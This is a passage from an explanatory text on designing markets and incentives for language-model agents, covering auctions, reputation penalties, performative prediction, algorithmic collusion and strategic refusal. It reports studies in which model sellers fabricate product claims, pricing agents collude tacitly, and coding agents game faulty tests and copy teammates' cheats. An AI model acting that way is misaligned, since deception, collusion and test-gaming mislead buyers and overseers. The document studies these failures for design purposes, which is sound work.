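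Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose four models that make mistakes, and all of them are now old. A group of more capable models already bid close to their true values, which left little to improve. In a separate check of written plans, 45% of the plans from frontier models included an explanation of why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% for the four main models.

### Negotiation over agent protocols

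Agents with different owners increasingly exchange offers through shared standards such as Agent2Agent, which specifies how to send messages but not what makes a good deal. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding a layer that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. They carried out only part of the programme they outline, and report results for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, with 30 trials per condition.

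In the main task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If each takes all of its preferred good, the total value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. Agents that reached a deal through free conversation averaged 75% with one model and 76% with the other, about the same as an even split. A fixed format for offers raised this to 76% and 84%. Adding the checking layer changed the averages little, to 78% and 83%, and its main benefit was to make results less variable.

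In their second-price auction, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder who valued it at 90 won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 for that bidder in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. But if a rival bid 95, an agent that bid 100 would win and pay 95 for an item it valued at 90, a loss of 5. A designer who checked only who won would conclude that both models bid correctly under the rule.

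In a third task, three agents had to agree how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to their own set-up, so the result is weak evidence about the models.

### Penalising dishonest sellers without knowing the truth

In these auctions and matching markets, the designer knows the rule that makes honesty the best strategy for participants. An online marketplace often can't use such a rule because it can't check whether a seller's claims are true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a platform whose only evidence is customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*.

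One study simulated markets using real catalogues with about 794,000 products. Each seller is a language model that sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. Buyers prefer products with more desirable attributes, so sellers can win sales by inventing them. Even when told to be honest, the models fabricated attributes at rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

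The obvious remedy is to lower a seller's reputation in proportion to its complaints, but this also punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints. It is also too lenient towards trusted sellers, if buyers scrutinise their claims less and so complain less about each false one. Yang and colleagues' rule, CARP, addresses both problems. In each round, a seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, recovers slightly and then falls by

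c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates, c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a better reputation. The platform shows r to the seller as a rating of up to five stars, and a lower rating means fewer sales.

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%. An honest seller then loses nothing. If λ is 3.6, as in the experiments, a five-star seller with a complaint rate of 27.5% loses 4.6 × 0.2 × c = 0.92c. A seller with half that rating and the same complaint rate loses 0.56c.

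To set τ, the platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the lowest complaint rates. This works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which may not be true when most sellers fabricate. To set λ, the platform has to assume how much less buyers scrutinise trusted sellers, because it never learns which buyers were misled.

CARP was the best of the tested penalties at protecting buyers without hurting honest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under three standard reputation systems and 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints.

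An ideal seller would notice that false claims reduce its sales and stop making them. To find out whether language models do this, Yang and colleagues compared four conditions. In two of them, the sellers received a generic note asking them to review their approach. In the last, sellers whose reputation had fallen received a note called SPARC, which pointed out the fall and told them to reverse whatever they had changed in their last listing. The note did not mention honesty.

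| Penalty | Note to the seller | Effect on the share of added claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Generic | Between 2 points lower and 4 points higher |
| Yes | Generic | About the same as with the generic note alone |
| Yes | SPARC, kept in memory | 17 to 62 points lower than with the generic note alone |

The penalty on its own barely changed what the sellers wrote, but it still protected buyers because sellers with a poor reputation reached fewer of them. So a penalty can limit the harm agents do even when it fails to deter them, and a designer should measure these two effects separately.

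Yang and colleagues attribute the large drop in the last row to self-interest, arguing that the sellers lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But SPARC also included an instruction to undo the last change, which the generic note did not. The experiment had no condition in which sellers received that instruction without a penalty, so some of the drop may have occurred because the sellers were following the instruction.

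Spelling out the consequences in advance was less effective. When the prompt explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales, sellers often mentioned this in their reasoning but still fabricated about half of their added claims. In a separate test under pressure to win, fabrication rates with a similar warning were 81% for Gemma, 72% for Llama, 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini. A platform that wants to influence sellers' agents should therefore state the consequences in its rules and repeat them in the message that reports a lost star, although it can't make another company's agent remember that message.

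Designers who tune a penalty for a perfectly rational cheater can also underestimate the damage. A perfectly rational seller would fabricate just enough to stay within the tolerated complaint rate, which would mislead 2.3% of buyers. When Yang and colleagues told language models to do this, the models fabricated too much and lost their reputation, but they misled 24–35% of buyers, more than ten times as many.

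### Did the agent misunderstand, or did it refuse?

An agent may break a rule because it misunderstands the rule or because it has found a better option than following it. Clearer rules help in the first case, but in the second they may only help the agent break them more effectively.

One way to distinguish them is to calculate whether the agent gained from the departure. Under the Boston mechanism, Hoshino and colleagues' agents usually got a better or equal match when they misreported, which suggests deliberate strategy. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often made them worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped. Those agents were probably trying to manipulate the mechanism and getting it wrong. In Yang and colleagues' market, fabrication was profitable without a penalty, so it fitted the incentives. With the penalty, fabrication lost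 the sellers business, and it looks more like a failure to connect the lost sales with the false claims.

A designer can also change the explanation without changing the incentives. The bidders who improved after one sentence about the payment rule had evidently misunderstood it. If an agent keeps departing from a rule after a clear explanation, the designer can increase the penalty for departing and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Some errors, such as the bias towards the first offer in Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, may persist after both changes, and the designer then has to change how the options are presented.

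### Influencing the owners instead

Even if an agent ignores a fee, its owner may respond to it. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of model, prompt and tools as a game between owners. They propose that mediators should influence which agents people deploy, before those agents meet.

In an invented example, two companies send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a cheap model or a strong one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The strong models and the tool create more value but cost more, and the tool also increases the second company's share of that value.

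| Outcome | Company 1 | Company 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: cheap models with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Equilibrium if the platform bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies would prefer strong models without the tool to the original equilibrium, but neither has a reason to be the only one to pay for a strong model. Banning the tool raises the total further, although it leaves the second company slightly worse off. A fee above 0.05 would also stop the second company from using the tool, because that is all it gains from the tool when both models are cheap.

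Madmon and Tennenholtz also use k-implementation to get two owners who prefer different message formats to choose the same one, at no cost to the mediator. All this assumes that owners know how well each combination of agents performs, which they would have to learn from trials.

### Rules and reports in natural language

Language models allow a mechanism to accept more than bids and rankings from agents. An agent could submit a written plan, and another model could decide whether to adopt it, judge the result and set the payment. But a persuasive plan could raise the agent's pay by influencing the judge.

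Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes that a report may influence the decision but not the evaluation that determines its author's payment. If a company hires an agent to move its software to a new system, it can use the agent's plan to choose how to proceed, but should pay according to hidden tests or a later audit. In practice some influence may leak through, for example because language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains best if

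γ > D + 2Lε.

γ is how much more the adviser earns from honest advice than from the best alternative when its report doesn't influence the evaluation. D is the most it could gain from the decision, L is how much its pay can vary with the evaluation, and ε is the most its report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations.

If γ is 0.15, D is 0.04, L is 1 and ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.14, which is below γ, so honesty is best. If ε were 0.1, the right-hand side would be 0.24, which is above γ. Doubling the adviser's pay would then raise γ to 0.3, but it would also double L and raise the right-hand side to 0.44. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it can't compensate for a judge that is too easy to influence. Random independent audits can compensate for this, because they reduce the leak in proportion to how often they replace the ordinary evaluation.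 These results are theorems, not experimental findings, so a designer would still have to measure how far a report can sway a particular judge.

### Designing for measured responses

The evidence favours rules whose best strategy is easy to recognise, even over rules with better properties in theory. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always submitted honest rankings under random serial dictatorship, a very simple procedure, but Gemini often misreported under top trading cycles. Even when Zhu and colleagues replaced rankings with simpler questions about one school at a time, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 8% of its decisions wrong.

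Payments and penalties should be based on how agents respond to them. A platform can try several penalties on the models its sellers use, record how much each reduces false claims, and use the results to choose one. If false claims don't fall as the penalty rises, a harsher penalty will mainly limit how many buyers those sellers reach, and clearer feedback may do more to change what they write.

These measurements apply to the models tested and may not hold even for closely related ones, as the two Llama models showed. Since an owner can replace the model behind an agent without telling anyone, a platform should repeat a few tests with known best answers whenever a new model appears or an agent's behaviour changes. In an auction, it should vary the rival bids so that a wrong bid lowers the agent's payoff.

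None of these matching, auction or reputation experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates in them probably overstate how often current agents misunderstand a rule. Better understanding will make good rules work better but bad ones easier to exploit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could already profit from misreporting their preferences under the Boston mechanism, where people often misreport without finding the best lie.

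## Why do designs stop working once agents adapt to them?

A designer measures how agents respond and uses the results to change the rules. The agents then adapt to the new rules, and their behaviour may no longer match the measurements. This can happen even if no agent tries to distort the designer's estimates.

### The Lucas critique

Suppose an agent buys paper for an office that uses 10 boxes a month. The marketplace occasionally offers a one-month discount without warning. Whenever it does, the agent buys 30 boxes and then nothing for the next two months. The operator sees that discounts triple the agent's purchases and makes the discount permanent. The agent no longer has a reason to stock up, so it buys 10 boxes a month. The office's needs and the agent's preferences haven't changed, but the agent now expects the discount to last.

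In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies. His objection, known as the *Lucas critique*, is that a pattern estimated under old rules may not hold under new ones, because behaviour depends partly on the rules people expect to face.

One of Lucas's examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller that sees its price rise can't immediately tell whether demand for its own goods has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. In simplified form,

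output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

If sellers expect 2% inflation, a year of 5% inflation raises output by 3k, where k is the rise in output per percentage point of unexpected inflation. But if the government keeps inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. A model fitted to the earlier years would wrongly predict a permanent gain. It might still forecast well as long as policy stayed the same, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new rule.

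One remedy is to estimate the needs and costs behind the agent's behaviour. A designer who knows how much paper the office uses and what storage costs can work out what the agent will buy under any pattern of discounts. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique for machine learning: a model fitted directly to behaviour under one policy is biased under another, whereas a model of the underlying decisions can be solved again for the new policy. Designers therefore have a reason to infer utilities instead of just recording responses, although their predictions will still be wrong if they assume the wrong decision process.

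Changing the rules gradually may also help. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by economists including Leeper and Zha that old estimates can remain usable after a modest change, because the public takes a long time to notice it. Lucas had already argued that economists can't generally count on people adapting slowly. For example, when the government announces a temporary tax surcharge, people immediately change the share of their remaining income that they spend. Software that reads the fee schedule before every purchase may adapt even faster. Small steps are still useful because they limit the harm from a wrong forecast and let the designer check it before going further.

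Lucas advised announcing policy as a clear rule. If the marketplace operator publishes its discount schedule, the agent and the operator expect the same future prices, so the operator can calculate how the agent will plan its purchases. If the operator changes prices unpredictably, it also has to guess what the agent expects.

### Refitting a rule to the behaviour it produces

Many operators respond to changing behaviour by refitting their rule to the latest data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the effects of this refitting. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

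The same feedback arises when a platform chooses the share x of its listings to inspect. Let c be the share of listings with false claims. Undetected false claims cost the platform c(1 − x), and inspections cost x²/2. If c were fixed, the best choice would be x = c. But inspection deters false claims, so suppose c = 0.6 − 0.5x.

A platform that starts with no inspections sees false claims in 60% of listings, so it inspects 60%. False claims fall to 30%, so it cuts inspections to 30%, and false claims rise to 45%. The swings get smaller until the platform inspects 40% of listings and finds false claims in 40% of them, at which point refitting the inspection rate to the latest data no longer changes it.

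This is a *stable point*, a rule that is best for the behaviour it produces. An *optimal point* is a rule with the lowest loss after allowing for how behaviour responds. Let D(θ) be the distribution of behaviour z under the rule θ, and ℓ(z; θ) the designer's loss. Then

θ is stable if no other rule θ′ has a lower expected ℓ(z; θ′) when z comes from D(θ);

θ is optimal if no other rule θ′ has a lower expected ℓ(z; θ′) when z comes from D(θ′).

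In the example, the optimal inspection rate is 55%. False claims then fall to 32.5%, and the platform's total loss is about 0.298, compared with 0.32 at the stable point. The stable point has too few inspections because refitting treats the current rate of false claims as given and so ignores the deterrent effect of inspections. Perdomo and colleagues show that when agents respond strategically, the optimal point is the designer's best commitment in a Stackelberg game. A designer who only refits gives up part of the advantage of moving first.

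Refitting doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that behaviour can shift per unit change in the rule. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from its best value, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the behaviour changes. In the example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so each refit halves the distance to the stable point. If sellers responded twice as strongly, with c = 0.6 − x, the platform would inspect 60% of listings, find no false claims, stop inspecting, see false claims return to 60%, and repeat this forever.

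Smaller adjustments can stop such swings. If the platform moves only halfway to its new target each time, it goes from 0% to the stable point, 30%, and stays there. But *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) finds that gradual updates are not guaranteed in general to reach a stable point once the sensitivity reaches γ/β. Suppose tighter inspection drove away honest sellers, so that the share of false claims always exceeded the inspection rate and rose faster than it. Even tiny steps would then lead the platform towards inspecting everything.

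The platform could also refit to all its past data instead of only the latest round. After seeing false claims at 60% and then 0%, it would inspect 30% of listings from then on. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a much more general result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If a designer updates its rule with any no-regret algorithm and then picks at random among the rules the algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable however agents respond, meaning that no single rule would have done much better on the data the mixture generates. This holds even when no single rule is stable, which can happen if behaviour jumps when the rule crosses a threshold.

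Refitting also converges more easily if only some agents respond. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if the rule affects only half of the data, refitting can still converge when that half is twice as sensitive as it could be if the rule affected all of the data.

All these methods aim for stability, but a stable design may still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a loss like the one above, stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how strongly the loss depends on behaviour. The gap is therefore small when agents respond weakly, but it can be large when they respond strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable point is the worst possible choice for the designer.

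To find the optimal point, the designer needs to measure how agents respond, which it can do with a trial on part of the population. The platform could inspect 40% of listings from one random group of sellers and 50% from another. If the rate of false claims is 40% in the first group and 35% in the second, raising inspections by ten percentage points lowers false claims by five, and the platform can calculate that it should inspect 55%. It would need about 1,500 listings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trial must also last long enough for the sellers to adapt.

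The results of even a careful trial can go out of date. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) finds that language-model agents play differently depending on the history they have seen, which conflicts with Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that the same rule always produces the same behaviour. A platform that returns to an old inspection rate may not get the old behaviour back, so it should repeat the trial from time to time.

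### When agents work to the measure

Sometimes agents respond to a rule in a way that makes the data it was based on useless. Suppose a company's agent repairs software, and the company records its work as closed support tickets. In 10 hours, the agent closes 5 tickets with real fixes, each of which takes 2 hours and is worth 1 to the company. Every closed ticket in the record is worth 1, so the company starts to pay the agent per ticket. But the agent can also close a ticket in half an hour without fixing anything. It now closes 20 tickets this way in 10 hours, four times as many as before, and the value of its work falls from 5 to 0.

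Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain such failures with a model in which an agent divides its effort among several tasks. A bonus makes the agent work harder on the measured task, but it also draws effort away from the others. Their example is teachers who receive bonuses for test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

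For an agent that doesn't mind risk and has one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × s.

B₁ is the value to the designer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and s is 0.6, the bonus should be 0.4 per unit of measured work. If s is 1, there should be no bonus. If the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, any positive bonus should be smaller still.

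Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed payment is best when the unmeasured task is essential and any bonus would make the agent abandon it. This assumes that the agent will do some useful work without a bonus, which they justify by pointing out that people enjoy working up to a point. A language model instructed to do a job properly may also work without a bonus, but an owner who pays for every minute of computing has a reason to make it do as little as the fixed payment allows.

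As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a designer should give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the others to a second agent, with weaker ones. When the important work is hard to measure, the designer can also restrict activities that compete with it. For instance, the company might forbid the repair agent to close a ticket without changing any code, although the agent may then learn to make trivial changes.

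The company could instead audit a random share q of closed tickets and fine the agent f for each trivial closure it finds. If the company pays w per ticket, the agent earns 0.5w an hour from real fixes and an average of 2(w − qf) an hour from trivial closures. Real fixes pay better if qf exceeds 0.75w, so a company that audits 10% of tickets needs a fine of more than 7.5 times the payment. If the company can only withhold payment for the trivial closures it finds, f equals w and it has to audit more than 75% of closed tickets.

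A measure that works for one agent may fail for a more capable one. In the example, an agent that hadn't discovered trivial closures would have kept making real fixes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour would be safe. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The theorem doesn't show how close any particular agent is to that limit, but it gives owners good reason to recheck a measure whenever they install a stronger model.

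### Sellers that learn not to compete

Agents adapt to each other as well as to the designer. The designer of a marketplace may expect competition to keep prices low, but sellers that meet repeatedly can learn that undercutting a rival provokes retaliation.

Suppose two sellers each earn 3 a round at a high price and 1 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 5 for one round, after which both charge the competitive price forever. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the price high is worth 3/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Both sellers therefore keep their prices high if δ is at least 0.5, and they don't need to communicate or agree on anything to do so.

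Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that sellers using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each action's long-run value, can learn to charge more than the competitive price after long training. The sellers punished price cuts with several rounds of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of pricing agents to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they collude. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the result also held with GPT-5.2. Instructions that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. To test whether the agents were avoiding price wars, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's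 reasoning with text that recommended avoiding one. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

These markets were unusually uniform because the competing agents were nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told the patient agents, but not the myopic ones, to maximise profit over a long period.

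| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model, one adaptive Q-learning agent | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when agents differed in patience, data or algorithm, but not when they differed in model size. In that case, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. A marketplace could encourage diversity by attracting more sellers and by not giving them all the same pricing tool or the same data on rivals.

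Field evidence also suggests that collusion depends on who else uses the software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A platform testing a pricing tool should therefore give it to all the sellers in some markets and none in others. If it gave the tool to only one seller in each market, it might see no effect on prices, then find that prices rose once every seller had it.

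A platform can also make undercutting more attractive by showing cheaper sellers to more customers, a rule called *price-directed prominence*. If the extra customers raise the one-round profit from undercutting from 5 to 7, the sellers in the example collude only if δ is at least 0.67. If the seller that undercut also keeps some of its advantage afterwards, earning 2 a round instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.8.

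Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest tested such rules in 2023, in theory and on simulated Q-learning sellers. They found that the rules could lower prices and benefit both consumers and the platform. In the simulations, however, this could require the platform to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally, as in the version where the price cutter keeps its advantage. Keppo and colleagues caution that such rules target Q-learning and that language-model sellers may respond differently. The platform must also want low prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of consumers' shopping agents.

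### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from each other how to break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass a test. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

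When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

The shared record had an even larger effect. The figures below come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

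| What the agent saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw its verdict cheated. In another experiment, with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents that cheating is tolerated, while any visible cheat shows them how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but agents can still copy the method. A designer who estimated a penalty's effect on isolated agents would miss both effects.

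Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. In another test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and the system accepted nothing. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

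The habit of cheating didn't always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore limit the spread, although Vaid did not test this as a remedy.

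Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on its model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so a model's resistance may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in an ordinary market.

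Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work. If agents learn how to cheat from rejected attempts, deleting those attempts from the shared record would also make sense, but nobody has yet tested whether this stops cheating from spreading.

### Owners who change their agents

Even if an agent follows its instructions perfectly, its owner may respond to a new rule by changing those instructions. Kolumbus and Nisan showed in 2022 that owners can gain by misstating their preferences to their own learning agents. This can happen even in a second-price auction, where an honest bid is always a best response.

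Suppose two no-regret agents bid repeatedly for items worth 10 to the first owner and 8 to the second. The first agent learns to win. The second agent loses with any bid up to 8, so it has little reason to prefer one such bid to another and may keep bidding well below 8. If the second owner instead tells its agent that the items are worth 12, that agent learns to win and the first agent makes the scattered losing bids. If those bids average 5, the second owner pays an average of 5 for items worth 8, so it gains 3 a round by overstating the items' value to its own agent.

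Kolumbus and Nisan found that in first-price auctions, owners do best by telling their agents the truth. Switching to a first-price auction could remove this problem, but a designer who estimates values from bids would have to work out how far each agent bids below its value.

Owners can also let their agents pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two no-regret agents learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. The first owner then has its agent pay the other slightly more than 1/3 whenever that agent cooperates. The second agent learns to cooperate while the first continues to defect. This raises the first owner's earnings to almost 1.67 and the second's to slightly more than 1/3.

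In an auction, such payments come at the seller's expense. Suppose an item is worth 10 to one agent and 7 to another. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the first agent wins and pays 7. If the first agent offers the second 0.1 for each bid of zero, the second agent earns more by bidding zero than by bidding 7 and losing. The first agent then pays the seller nothing and spends only the 0.1.

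Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in second-price auctions with any number of learning bidders whose values differ, owners have a reason to use payments, and the seller's revenue can fall towards zero. Owners also have a reason to use payments in first-price auctions, where the seller's revenue with two bidders is low but still positive.

A minimum price would protect some of the revenue. If the seller in the example sets a minimum of 6, the first agent has to pay 6 even when the second bids zero. But the seller can no longer use the bids to choose that minimum, because an agent that values the item at 7 and one that values it at 1 would both accept 0.1 to bid zero. The seller would have to rely on bids from before the payments began or on prices in other markets. If it mistakenly set the minimum at 11, the item would go unsold.

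## What if agents foresee how their behaviour will be used?

When searching for a working incentive, the designer takes every refusal as sincere. In the earlier example, the task costs the agent 0.55, and the designer halves the range of possible costs after each response. A myopic agent accepts the offer of 0.6 because it gains 0.05. An agent that knows how the designer searches can foresee that if it refuses 0.6, the designer will conclude that the task costs more than that and offer 0.7 in the next round.

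With a discount factor of γ, the agent's two options are worth

accept now: 0.05 + 0.05γ + 0.05γ² + ... = 0.05/(1 − γ)

refuse once, then accept: 0 + 0.15γ + 0.15γ² + ... = 0.15γ/(1 − γ).

Refusing is better when 0.15γ exceeds 0.05, which happens when the discount factor γ is above one third. This requires very little patience, since an agent with a discount factor of one third would take a third of a coin now over a whole coin in the next round.

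A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, does best by refusing 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 and then accepting 0.775. The designer concludes that the task costs between 0.75 and 0.775. The designer cannot detect the strategy from the record, because an honest agent with a cost of 0.76 would have given the same answers.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985, in a model of a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is. When the firm produces a lot, the planner learns that it can and demands more next time. A firm that foresees this holds back, even if producing more would pay off this year.

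The ratchet also affects a designer who has found an offer that works and wants to pay less. Suppose the agent has accepted 0.6, which earns it 0.05 a round, and the designer tries 0.56, which would earn it 0.01. If a refusal makes the designer return to 0.6 for good, the agent does better by refusing whenever 0.05γ exceeds 0.01, which is true for any discount factor γ above 0.2. The closer an offer is to the agent's true cost, the less the agent loses by refusing it.

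By refusing, the agent protects its *information rent*, the surplus it earns only because the designer doesn't know its type. An agent that learns without looking ahead can lose this rent. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) studies an agent with a fixed private type that commits to a learning algorithm while a platform adapts its terms. The platform can manipulate any no-regret algorithm and eventually take the agent's entire surplus. The paper also constructs a safer algorithm that keeps testing whether the platform's policy is constant. It learns as fast as possible if the policy is constant and otherwise prevents the platform from extracting the rent. Owners therefore have good reason to deploy agents that guard against a designer who is learning.

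### When patience helps the designer

In the task example, the designer stops searching once the cost appears to be within 0.01 of the most it can pay. An agent that refuses even the last offer earns nothing from then on, so even the most patient agent eventually accepts. The designer gets the task done but may pay almost 0.8 for it.

In policy teaching, payments depend on the states an agent visits, so the agent may be able to collect some payments without following the target policy. Suppose that under the designer's last offer, the agent would gain 0.2 in one round by following its own policy, after which the designer would give up and stop paying. Following the target policy would gain it only 0.05 a round, but for as long as it complied. A myopic agent would take the 0.2, while a forward-looking agent with discount factor γ would compare 0.2 with 0.05/(1 − γ) and comply if γ exceeded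 0.75.

Zhang and Parkes report that a simple teaching rule works on a sufficiently patient agent if the available incentives are large enough to produce the target policy. Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer cares only about the target behaviour and that the agent prefers any change to none, which limits the result's use. Most designers also care what they pay, and an agent that faces charges or lost options would prefer that the designer give up.

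### Buyers that refuse in order to lower the price

A seller that learns from a buyer's responses has the same problem. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) takes its example from online advertising exchanges, where many auctions attract only one bidder. In those auctions, the seller's minimum price determines its revenue, and the same buyer may return thousands of times a day.

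Suppose each advertising slot is worth 0.5 to the buyer and the seller sets prices with a no-regret algorithm. If the buyer accepts every price below 0.5, the seller learns to charge nearly 0.5. If the buyer accepts only prices below 0.05, the seller learns to charge about 0.05, and a better learning algorithm only makes the price fall sooner. The seller still has almost no regret, because regret is calculated with the buyer's refusals held fixed, and any higher price would have sold nothing.

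Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. By this measure, the seller loses about 0.45 a round. They also define the buyer's *horizon* as 1 + γ + γ² + ..., where γ is the buyer's discount factor. The horizon is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the buyer. When there are many rounds, it is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a γ of 0.9 and 100 for a γ of 0.99.

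For a buyer whose value never changes, they propose a simple algorithm. The seller starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal, and never raises it. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.5 and its discount factor is 0.9. If it refuses a price p, it loses 0.5 − p now and saves about 1% of p in every later round, which is worth about 0.09p in total. It therefore refuses until the price reaches about 0.456 and accepts from then on. The seller earns about 10% less than it would by charging a truthful buyer 0.5 throughout. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by only 0.1%, the buyer accepts at about 0.495, and the seller earns only 1% less.

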